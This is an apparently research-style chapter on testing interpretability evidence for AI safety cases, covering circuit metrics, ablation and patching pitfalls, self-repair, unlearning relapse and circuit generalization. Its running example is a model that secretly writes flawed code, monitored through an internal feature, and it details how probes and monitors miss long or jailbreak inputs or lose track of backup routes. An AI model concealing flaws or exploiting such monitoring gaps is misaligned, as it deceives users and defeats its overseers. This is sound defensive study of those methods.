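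The formula can give extreme values when the corrupted input changes the score very little, because the denominator is then close to zero. Wu and Barez (2026) encountered this problem in *Query Circuits* when they looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to one exam question. On one question the whole model scored −0.04, the corrupted run −0.16 and the circuit 0.10, which gives a faithfulness of 2.15. Another circuit got −1.57. Their alternative divides the absolute difference between the circuit's score and the model's by the same denominator, subtracts the result from 1, and replaces negative values with 0. Both circuits then score 0. When a safety case reports an average faithfulness, a reviewer should check that scores like 2.15 are not inflating it.

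**The complement test** checks whether a model needs a circuit to do a task. Analysts remove the circuit and see whether the rest of the model, called the complement, can still do the task. If it can't, the circuit is necessary. This differs from high faithfulness, which shows that the circuit is sufficient because it can reproduce the model's behavior on its own. A claim that removing a circuit removes a capability depends on the complement test, because the complement is the model the company would release.

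**Completeness** is a stricter requirement: the circuit and the full model should respond in the same way to further damage. For every subset K of the circuit's components, the incompleteness score

|m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)|

should be small, where ∖ means "with these components knocked out". Imagine a model that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which can do the task. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful. But if K is the whole of C₁, nothing remains of the circuit, while the model carries on with C₂, and the large gap exposes the omission.

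Testing every subset of a circuit's components is impractical because the number of subsets doubles with each added component. *Interpretability in the Wild* removed the same subset from the circuit and the full model, then measured the gap between their scores. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. But when the researchers built subsets one component at a time, always adding the component that widened the gap most, they found gaps of up to 3.09. That is 87% of the full model's score, even though the circuit was 87% faithful. A company that tested only random subsets would have wrongly concluded that the circuit was complete.

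**Minimality** guards against padding. For every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other components such that removing v as well as K makes a large difference:

|m(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − m(C∖K)|

The test must include K to account for duplicate circuits. In the model with two identical circuits, removing one component v of C₁ changes nothing while C₂ is intact. Once K includes all of C₂, removing v makes the model fail the task, so v counts as needed. An analyst who measured only the effect of removing v by itself would discard it.

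### Six circuits under test

None of these measures has a set threshold for passing. In October 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned similar criteria into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Each test has a null hypothesis, a claim that analysts keep unless the data contradict it.

- **Equivalence.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. Shi and colleagues allowed the circuit to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
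- **Independence.** The null hypothesis is that, once the circuit is gone, the score of what remains is statistically independent of the full model's score. If the two still rise and fall together, the remainder holds information relevant to the task.
- **Minimality.** Shi and colleagues add a random, presumably useless path to the circuit and measure how much the score changes when they remove one of its connections. The null hypothesis is that removing a given connection from the real circuit changes the score more than at least 90% of these useless removals do.

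The tests covered six published circuits. Two came from transformers that researchers had compiled from short programs, so the true circuit was known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models, two in GPT-2 small and two in much smaller transformers.

| Circuit | Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled, proportion | Work out what share of the tokens are "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
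| Compiled, reversal | Reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Continue a pattern seen earlier in the text | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Predict the next variable name in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Complete the "Mary and John" sentence | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Give a war an end year later than its start year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

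Shi and colleagues found that only the compiled circuits passed every test. Both circuits from GPT-2 small, the largest model in the set, failed all of them. The researchers could delete about half the connections in the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

Shi and colleagues also ran easier tests that compared each discovered circuit with random ones. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. But with one common ablation method, which substitutes activity from a similar sentence with the key words changed, removing the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This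 did not happen with zero ablation. The researchers concluded that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage its removal causes.

A developer who used these tests in a safety case would have a problem with the burden of proof. In the three strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so a circuit passes unless the data show a fault, and a small or noisy experiment is less likely to show one. Shi and colleagues did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault. For a claim that the safety case depends on, the developer should start by assuming that the model still does Y at an unacceptable rate after the removal, and collect enough data to reject that assumption.

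### Necessary, readable and repairable, but not transferable

A component can pass several tests at once and still not do what its label implies. In June 2026, Quirke tested this on attention heads in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, made by Qwen, Llama and Mistral's developers. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke distinguished four kinds of evidence:

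1. **Necessity.** Removing the head damages one kind of task more than the others.
2. **Decodability.** A simple classifier can tell from the head's activity which task or operation the prompt calls for.
3. **Reversal.** Putting the head's original activity back into the same prompt repairs the damage.
4. **Transfer.** Moving the head's activity from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt makes the model add.

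The heads did well on the first three. Quirke tested 18 combinations of model and task, including a control task on factual recall, and in 13 of them found a set of up to five heads whose removal selectively damaged the task. Classifiers identified the kind of task from the selected heads with 76% to 93% accuracy.

Qwen's clock-time problems were a promising case for transfer. Removing five heads cut the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, making it about 6.5 times less likely, and by at most 0.486 on any other kind of task. Restoring the leading head's activity at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied that head's activity from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. The rise was larger, 1.338, in a control where the copied activity came from a prompt that called for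 the same operation as the target. The head was therefore carrying something about the prompt in general, and without the control a researcher could have reported that it carried the instruction to add.

None of the heads that Quirke put through all four tests passed them all. But Quirke ran the full transfer test in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computational task, and only on attention heads. The method can detect a transferable state in some conditions. Adding a known task direction to prompts that left the task unspecified raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80%, but the same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly called for the opposite task. In a tiny purpose-built model, the method overrode an explicit instruction, but only in one of three training runs. So a transferable state may exist somewhere Quirke did not test, or in a form that this method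 cannot transfer.

The company's monitor does not need F to transfer between requests, but transfer matters if the safety case calls F "the intention to hide a flaw". If that label is correct, copying F's activity from a request where the model hid a flaw into one where it would have disclosed a flaw should prevent the disclosure. Copying the activity from another request that the model answered honestly should not. Without both experiments, the company has shown that F affects the model's behavior, but not that F represents an intention to hide a flaw.

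### When ablation breaks the model

Every test so far relies on the altered model behaving like a version of the original. If an ablation stops the behaviour only by forcing the network into an unnatural state, the test overestimates the probability of necessity.

The choice of replacement value affects this risk. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value and need not be neutral for the model. Hanna and colleagues describe how zeroing can mislead. Some neurons have values up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and just rounding those values can ruin a model. A search for neurons that respond differently to sentences and to lists of nonsense words will tend to pick out these neurons because the differences in their responses are large too. Zeroing them then wrecks the model's language, and the researcher may conclude that the search has found a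 "language network".

Replacing a component's activity with its average, or with its value on another input, keeps the model closer to normal. However, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that these methods delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If F had the same activity on every coding request, replacing it with its average over coding requests would change nothing, and the company might wrongly conclude that F was unnecessary. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing the component's activity with the constant that least harms the model's performance. Any remaining damage is harder to attribute to a badly chosen constant.

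None of these choices guarantees a natural state. Grant and colleagues give a geometric proof. Suppose the natural states for some category fill a disc of radius r, and take two states on its edge, one due east of the centre and one due north. Copying the east–west coordinate of the first into the second produces a state r√2 from the centre, which is outside the disc even though each coordinate came from a natural state. The same thing can happen with almost any shape. Grant and colleagues also measured how far states drift from natural ones under three popular methods, including reconstruction with sparse autoencoders, and found drift in all three.

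Drift is harmless if it has no effect on later layers. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour only on inputs the researchers did not try. They stress that the harm depends on the claim. If the company wants to explain why the original model wrote flawed code, an unnatural state undermines the evidence. If it plans to ship the model with F ablated, how the original worked matters less than whether the unnatural state has created a new fault.

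### When patching opens a new route

Patching can mislead in the opposite direction, by making an irrelevant part of the model look sufficient. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion and built a tiny network to demonstrate it. The network takes a number x and computes three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. Its output is

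0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The signal travels through h₃. The output does not depend on h₁, so h₁ is disconnected. h₂ is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it changed, but it never changes.

Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, but only along the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for the input 1 and (5, 0, 5) for the input 5, so they differ by 4 in h₁ and not at all in h₂. The patch spreads that difference over both, adding 2 to each, and the hidden values become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had moved the signal in h₃, even though h₃ hasn't changed. The patch has used variation in h₁, which doesn't affect the output, to activate h₂, which the network otherwise never uses.

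Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the "Mary and John" task. They used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. In an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, patching along the trained direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. Patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, had a slight opposite effect (−8%). When the researchers deleted the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues recommend this check rather than abandoning patching, and they consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

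In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They argued that such directions are facts about how networks represent information, and that interpretability methods ought to find them. They also argued that the check rejects good explanations. When applied to h₃ in the tiny network, the one direction everybody agrees is genuine, it gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They considered the GPT-2 result too weak to explain, because the patch flipped the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, while their own studies routinely reached far higher rates. They interpreted the result as a search that had failed to find anything.

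The calculation for h₃ depends on scaling. Wu and colleagues keep only the part of the direction that affects the output, which is shorter than the original, and patch along it without restoring its length. They say that restoring the length, as Makelov and colleagues do, would make the discrepancy worse, but in this network it removes the discrepancy and gives an output of 5. The mixed direction then also gives 5, so the check cannot distinguish the genuine direction from the illusory one. A network with a single output number is too simple to settle the matter, and Makelov and colleagues themselves say that its labels are artificial. They have a better response to the weakness of the GPT-2 result, because several components often share a task. Three components that each removed about half of the preference would together change the answer, even if none could do so alone.

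By 2026 researchers could measure the problem instead of arguing from examples. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the models behave as before, but an intervention can activate them. Liu and Chen could tell which of 1.4 million interventions had depended on the pathways by switching them off.

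Trained searches such as distributed alignment search tended to find the planted pathways. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of the successful interventions found by searches trained on the altered models worked mainly through a planted pathway, provided the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. The usual measures of how far a patched state lies from normal states did worse than chance at identifying such interventions on that task, because interventions that worked through the wrong pathway tended to be closer to normal than the others.

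In their own check, Liu and Chen rerun the intervention while holding every downstream neuron within the range it shows in natural runs that give the same answer, and measure how much of the effect disappears. The check works well when a hidden pathway drives individual neurons out of range, but it is unreliable when each neuron stays in range and only the combination is abnormal. In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, it flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions. In an unaltered Qwen model, it flagged about 30% of successful interventions on subject-verb agreement, in a search from which Liu and Chen had deliberately excluded the genuine signal. Illusions that the check can detect therefore seem rare in the older models when nobody searches for them, but a determined search can probably find them in a newer one.

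Feature F is less exposed than a direction from a trained search, because a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct activity and is not rewarded for changing the model's answer. It also lies in the residual stream. The company could still apply Liu and Chen's check to the 46 programs that became flawed when it forced F on. If most of the flaws disappeared when later neurons were kept within their natural range, even the modest PS of 0.05 would reflect a route the model does not normally take. But the company needs natural examples of the behaviour to set that range. Liu and Chen cut off the most extreme 0.1% at each end, and the company's 80 examples are far too few to locate those limits.

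## What if another component can do the same job?

When the company ablated F on the 80 prompts that had produced flawed programs, eight of them still did. One possible reason is redundancy, where other components can produce the same behaviour. Redundancy can make an important component look useless, and it can make a removal look complete when it isn't.

### The A-or-B case

Suppose Y occurs whenever component A or component B is active, and both are active on the test inputs.

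| Ablated | Does Y occur? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes |
| A | Yes |
| B | Yes |
| A and B | No |

When two components can do the same job, an analyst who ablates one at a time will correctly report that neither is necessary on its own. Both still matter, because together they account for all of Y.

Only ablating components jointly reveals that another component can do the same job, and the number of possible joint ablations grows quickly with the number of candidates. Twenty candidates form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples, and more than a million sets of all sizes. An autoencoder with 4,000 features, about the size of the one in *Towards Monosemanticity*, has 8 million pairs and nearly 11 billion triples.

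The analyst can use fewer runs by ablating all 20 candidates at once and, if Y stops, restoring each one alone. Restoring either A or B brings Y back, so the analyst finds both in 21 runs. But this fails if Y needs two components together, since restoring either one alone does nothing. It also fails if the model can't write working code with all 20 ablated.

In practice, A and B may not both be active. Redundant components can be arranged in at least three ways:

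- A and B run in parallel on the same inputs, as in the table. Recordings of the intact model show both.
- B is a backup that contributes little until A is damaged. Recordings of the intact model point to A alone, yet ablating A changes little because B compensates.
- A and B serve different inputs, as in the earlier example of separate directions for database and password flaws. Tests on A's inputs give no hint that B exists.

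The company can rule out the last arrangement for its eight surviving flaws, because F was on in all 80 original runs. To choose between the other two, it would have to find which component produces the flaws when F is ablated, then check whether it was active before the ablation.

### The discovery of self-repair

*Interpretability in the Wild* identified three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output in the "Mary and John" sentences. To check that they had not missed any, the researchers knocked out all three at once. The score fell by only 5% because other heads began to do the copying. The researchers labelled the eight most influential ones "backups". Four of these already behaved much like name movers in the intact model, but one mostly attended to the wrong name. The researchers guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts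 of a network so that it does not come to rely on any one of them.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same thing in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced a whole layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the answer. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally suppress the leading answer, also suppressed it less. Together, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest.

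After component A is ablated, a change in the MLP layers can look like a backup even when nothing has taken over A's job. Suppose A adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later MLP layer responds to A by subtracting 0.7. Ablating A also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. An analyst who looks only at the output will underestimate A's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied ordinary text rather than selected facts. They ablated attention heads one at a time in several model families, using a million tokens for some of them. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found repair in many later layers, but it was partial on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct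 contribution, so the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the output. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, and the rescaling then amplifies what is left.

The neurons that did the repair also changed between prompts. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where repair was strongest for one head in a small model, and no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of them. So the company could not list F's backups on one set of requests and assume the list holds for others.

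Rushing and Nanda were somewhat reassured that repair is incomplete. In a circuit search, the analyst only has to decide whether a component matters, and the most important components usually still stand out. A claim that Y has been removed requires more. If ablating a component cuts Y by 30%, the analyst has correctly identified it as important, but 70% of Y remains.

### Backups or counterweights?

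By 2026 researchers were looking for compensating components systematically, but they disagreed about what they were looking for. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, treat them as backups that can be dormant. They prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if analysts score components one at a time in the intact model. Their method therefore measures each candidate u twice:

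growth(u) = effect of ablating u with A gone − effect of ablating u with A present

An irrelevant component scores about zero, while a backup scores high. Once the analyst knows A, each remaining candidate needs only two ablations, so the total number of ablations rises in proportion to the number of candidates.

Gong and colleagues tested this on the name movers. Removing the three main heads lowered the model's preference for the right name from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times the damage that the separate effects would suggest. Their score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact model. The 94% fell to about 40% when they first removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not only on how much the model is damaged.

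The evidence is weaker outside that circuit. In 12 further tests covering four kinds of head, the scores agreed with directly measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads the method selected completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they beat each model's next most obvious candidates, a stronger comparison, in only five.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components do not switch on at all. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the verdict. Instead of simply deleting this core, the researchers varied its signal λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about truth) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). The contribution of a later component r was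 close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

If a backup component switched on only when the core failed, its output would stay flat as the core's signal weakened and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with negative γ a counterweight. For example, a component with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5 contributes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0 in the intact model, so it opposes the verdict. When the core's signal is removed, it contributes +0.5. A researcher running an ablation study would measure a gain of 1.5 and call it self-repair, even though the component followed the same rule throughout. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response.

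If Ahmad and colleagues are right, analysts have a better chance of finding compensating components before damaging any part of the model. The strength of a component's response correlated with how closely its input weights matched the core's output (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). But the researchers selected components whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, and they tested only one simple judgement. A component that hides security flaws might have no comparable set of words to identify it by.

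The two accounts are more similar than they sound. In Gong and colleagues' own data, the backup heads were already active, and their direct contribution rose gradually from 0.57 to 1.68 as more name movers were removed. The difference matters in practice because a search can miss some compensating components. Gong and colleagues rank components by the size of their effect and ignore its direction. The counterweight above goes from −1.0 to +0.5, so its effect gets smaller even as it helps the behaviour survive, and their score would rank it low. A company searching for whatever compensates for F should record both size and direction.

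### From "we located it" to "we can remove it"

Even without backups, finding where a model holds something may not tell a developer where to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate each fact. For example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 92%. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" cuts that to 0.1%. The researcher then restores the original activity in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns.

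Hase and colleagues then edited the weights of one layer at a time to replace each fact with a false one. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At the editing method's default layer, edits worked slightly less well on facts that tracing had located there.

The edits succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, which may have left tracing little to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the test with other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, which is closest to what a removal claim needs. In these tests the choice of layer explained much less on average (58.5%), and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Information builds up in the residual stream from layer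 to layer, so an edit in one place can override what other layers supply. They caution that the result covers short factual prompts and may not hold for larger models.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit shows that a localization is correct. An earlier method had made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by steering 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because classifiers could detect truthfulness from their activity. With the original steering method, those 16 heads clearly beat random ones. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for any given set of heads. With these edits, the chosen heads and 16 random heads both did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five matched full fine-tuning. Apparently, a good enough edit can produce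 truthful answers from many places in the model, so its success is weak evidence of where the model normally represents truth.

A more hopeful view is that developers have been targeting the wrong stage. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes components that look up a fact and write it into the residual stream from later ones that extract it for an answer. If a developer disables only the extraction, the fact is still in the stream and another component may be able to read it, so targeting the lookup should be more robust. The study's baselines include random components, random MLP layers and all the MLP layers. These are the right kind of control because if training any MLP layer works as well, the localization has not helped.

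In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In Mistral, they fine-tuned only the 800 components that a circuit analysis had picked out, and compared this with fine-tuning 800 random components or the whole model. For arithmetic, the chosen components did no better than the random ones. When they trained the model to forget hazardous biology, it answered 73.6% of the test questions wrongly after training on the chosen components, 71.6% after training on random ones and 68.5% after training on the whole model. Localization helped, but most of the gain over training the whole model came from training fewer components, regardless of which ones.

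Chen and colleagues think this happens because circuits move during fine-tuning, especially the parts made of attention heads. A developer who freezes everything outside the current circuit also freezes components that the behaviour would have come to use. When the researchers instead took the circuit from a model that had already been through the fine-tuning, localization gave a clear advantage on arithmetic. An analysis of F in one checkpoint may therefore be a poor guide for the company in removing the flaws by further training.

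### Do removed behaviours come back?

Developers often keep training a model after removing something from it, and customers may fine-tune it too. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) tested how well the removal of hazardous biology knowledge survives further training in three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. The attack used a small add-on module and only 100 training steps on 100 example questions. Accuracy recovered to 64.5% after a standard removal method applied to the whole model, and to 58.4% after the paper's own localized method. The paper describes this as a significant slowing of recovery. It is an improvement, but 58.4% is still more than twice the 25% expected from guessing on these four-option questions.

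Other studies find the same pattern with different data. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrained models on the material they had been made to forget, and under several common unlearning methods the knowledge returned quickly. The paper's newer method resisted better, though not as well as a model retrained without the material. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), however, retrained models regained only part of their lost performance, and the shortfall was larger when the researchers had removed 30% to 50% of the knowledge than when they had removed less.

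These results do not prove that a hidden route survived, because a model that trains on the answers might learn them again. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) provides stronger evidence because its new training data did not contain the forgotten information. That information came back after training on sentences about different people or things in the same format as the forgotten information, but not after training on sentences about the same people or things in a different format. The model could not have learned the missing facts from those sentences, so it must have kept them in some form. A customer who fine-tunes on harmless data could therefore undo a removal by accident.

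### Consequences for monitoring and removal

Redundancy always threatens a removal claim, but it threatens a monitor only in some arrangements.

| Arrangement | Monitor on A | Removal of A |
|---|---|---|
| A and B active on the same inputs | Works, because A is active whenever Y occurs | Y continues through B |
| B compensates only when A is damaged | Works while A is intact | Y continues through B |
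| A and B serve different inputs | Misses Y on B's inputs | Y continues on B's inputs |

The eight surviving flaws therefore count against removing F but not against monitoring it. The company could do both by reading F's natural value just before overwriting it. A request that would have activated F would then still raise an alarm, even if a backup produced the flaw. The monitor would fail if F stopped activating while the backup still worked, which further training might cause.

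To support a claim of removal, the company would first ablate F and repeat its search, looking for components that now matter more on the eight programs that still have flaws. Suppose it finds G. It then ablates F and G together. If all 80 programs now work and have no flaws, the joint ablation has succeeded on these prompts, but by the rule of three, flaws could still survive on nearly 4% of similar prompts.

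The search for backup components should continue until the behaviour stops, even if it finds none at first. Suppose F, G and a third component H can each produce the flaw alone. With F ablated, ablating G as well changes nothing because H still produces the flaw, and ablating H instead changes nothing because G still does. A search that ablates one additional component at a time would therefore find no backup, even though the model still writes flawed code. In that case the company has to ablate larger groups, or ablate many candidates at once and restore them one at a time.

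Joint ablation and repeated search can find only routes that the test prompts activate, so finding routes used for other requests requires different prompts. Retraining can reveal some of the routes these methods miss. The company would fine-tune the altered model on ordinary, secure code, with F and G still held at their averages, and give the same training to a comparable model that never wrote hidden flaws. If flaws return only in the altered model, something that can produce them has survived. The company would then add a few flawed examples to the training data and compare how many training steps each model needs before it writes flawed code. If the altered model needs far fewer, the company has suppressed the behaviour without erasing it. That may be acceptable for a model whose weights stay fixed on the company's own servers, but not for one that customers can fine-tune.

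## Does the finding hold on inputs nobody tested?

Coverage is how well the prompts used to test a component represent the inputs the model will receive in use. The company tested F on requests for Python web-server code, but its customers may ask for C, paste in an entire codebase or debate a design over forty messages. If the model produces flaws through components other than F in those settings, the safety case could fail even if every number the company has reported is correct.

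To monitor its Gemini models, Google DeepMind trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Probes trained on short inputs did not generalize to long ones. One likely reason is that averaging scores across tokens dilutes the signal. Suppose each token in a 20-token attack scores 10 and every other token scores 0. The average is 1 in a 200-token prompt but 0.01 in a 20,000-token prompt, so an alarm threshold chosen on short prompts would miss the same attack in a long one. New designs that rely on the highest-scoring tokens helped with length, but broad generalization also required more varied training data. Jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) and multi-turn conversations remained difficult.

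If the company's monitor raises an alarm whenever F crosses the threshold on any token, it avoids dilution. But longer inputs are more likely to cause false alarms, because F could cross the threshold by accident on any of their tokens.

### Circuits found on one form of prompt

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) measured how well circuits carry over from one form of a task to another. They wrote 32 forms of four simple tasks. The "Mary and John" sentences, for instance, had two names or three, were in the active or passive voice, and sometimes used "Person X" and "Person Y" in place of names. In another task, entity binding, the prompt lists objects in boxes ("the fan is in box E, the computer is in box H") and asks what one box contains. Its forms differed in the number of boxes and in which box the question was about.

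For each form, Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts to find a circuit containing 5% of the model's connections. They measured each circuit's normalised faithfulness on 200 new prompts of the same form and on prompts of other forms. The table gives some of the results.

| Model and task | Circuit found on | Faithfulness on that form | Then tested on | Faithfulness there | Faithfulness of the circuit found there |
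|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, names | Two names | 0.90 | Three names | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Llama, names | Three names | 0.98 | Two names | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Qwen, boxes | First box | 0.80 | Eighth box | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| Qwen, boxes | Eighth box | 0.93 | First box | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2, names | Real names | 0.73 | "Person X" | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Llama, addition | Two numbers | 0.93 | Three numbers | 0.90 | 0.90 |

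A transfer counted as a failure if the circuit performed worse than the one found on the target form by more than random variation in the test prompts could explain. Of 136 pairs of forms, both circuits transferred in 43, only one in 86, and neither in 7. All nine pairs in a task about continuing a repeated sequence transferred both ways, but only 3 of the 21 pairs of "Mary and John" forms did. The outcome also depended on the model, since the circuits for the first and eighth boxes transferred in one direction in Qwen and in neither in Llama.

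When transfer is one-way, the result depends on the direction of the test. An analyst who found the three-name circuit and tried it on two names would report excellent generalization, while one who started with two names and tried three would report a failure. For its safety case, the company has to test whether what it found about F on its original requests also holds on the requests it expects from customers.

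These scores measure whether a circuit is sufficient by itself, so the first-box circuit could still be necessary for questions about the eighth box, despite its score of 0.27. Even in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the two shared 30% to 48% of their combined connections, compared with 58% for circuits found on two halves of the same form and under 3% for random circuits. A removal claim therefore needs its own test, in which the company ablates F on other kinds of request and counts the remaining flaws.

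Searching on a wider mix of prompts may not solve the problem, because a single score for the whole mix can hide it. Rai and colleagues looked for a single circuit in Llama on an equal mix of addition and box prompts. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the circuits found on each task alone. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the model apparently handles the two tasks differently. The mixed circuit had combined both mechanisms, and 98% of its connections appeared in at least one of the single-task circuits. With a cruder search method, two of nine pairs of tasks did not show this pattern.

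Suppose the company collects 100 flawed programs, 96 in Python and 4 in C, and ablating F fixes all the Python programs and none of the C ones. A reported success rate of 96% would be accurate but hide the complete failure on C. Reporting results separately for each kind of request would reveal the failure, if the company knew which kinds to separate. Rai and colleagues tried to find the groups automatically by clustering prompts by which connections mattered for each. This largely separated the forms in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, but in the other pairs it was not consistently better than random grouping. Clustering also provides no information about prompts that nobody has collected.

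### Matching the claim to the evidence

Testing every kind of request is impossible, so a safety case has to generalize from tested inputs to untested ones. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability findings often fail to generalize because researchers claim more than their experiments can support. They sort claims by the rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation (association, intervention and counterfactual), using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example.

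- **Association.** If a layer's activity predicts refusal, researchers can say that refusal is readable from that layer. They cannot say that the layer computes it.
- **Intervention.** If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, they can say so for the conditions they tested. They cannot say that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks.
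- **Counterfactual.** If a jailbreak succeeded, they can ask whether a particular change would have made the model refuse that prompt. The answer does not extend to other prompts without a model of how the parts interact.

Applied to feature F, the scheme gives roughly the following requirements.

| Claim | Evidence on the tested requests | What would let it generalize |
|---|---|---|
| F is active when the model hides a flaw | Recordings of F during flawed and sound programs | Recordings on new kinds of request, including some where F's other likely triggers appear without a flaw |
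| Switching F off prevents hidden flaws | Ablation with controls | Ablation on new kinds of request, or a tested reason why the differences between requests do not matter |
| This program would have been sound without F | A rerun with F off and everything else fixed | Nothing more for this program; an account of what triggers F for any other |
| F is the only cause of hidden flaws | Joint ablation and a search for backups | The same search on new kinds of request |
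| F represents an intention to hide flaws | Ablation and steering that change hiding and little else | The same effects across varied requests, including some that separate this label from its rivals |

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. Their pilot study classified claims largely by their verbs, and a researcher who writes that a layer "encodes" something may mean only that a probe can read it. But safety cases have readers outside the field, who are likely to take such words at face value.

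Other researchers would judge interpretability by its results on well-chosen practical tasks, without requiring a precise causal account. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is informative about another only if it rules out explanations that would pass the first and fail the second. That is a fair objection to using a single benchmark, but the formal guarantees they recommend depend on assumptions, such as that the concepts vary independently in the data. A developer would have to check that those assumptions hold in deployment.

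### A label is a prediction

One set of observations can fit several interpretations. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near them. Likewise, if the company's test requests all resemble old programming tutorials, and every flaw in the results is hidden, at least three labels fit F equally well but lead to different predictions about new cases.

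| New case | "Hidden flaw" | "Insecure code" | "Old tutorial style" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher asks for vulnerable code in a modern style, and the model labels it as vulnerable | F off | F on | F off |
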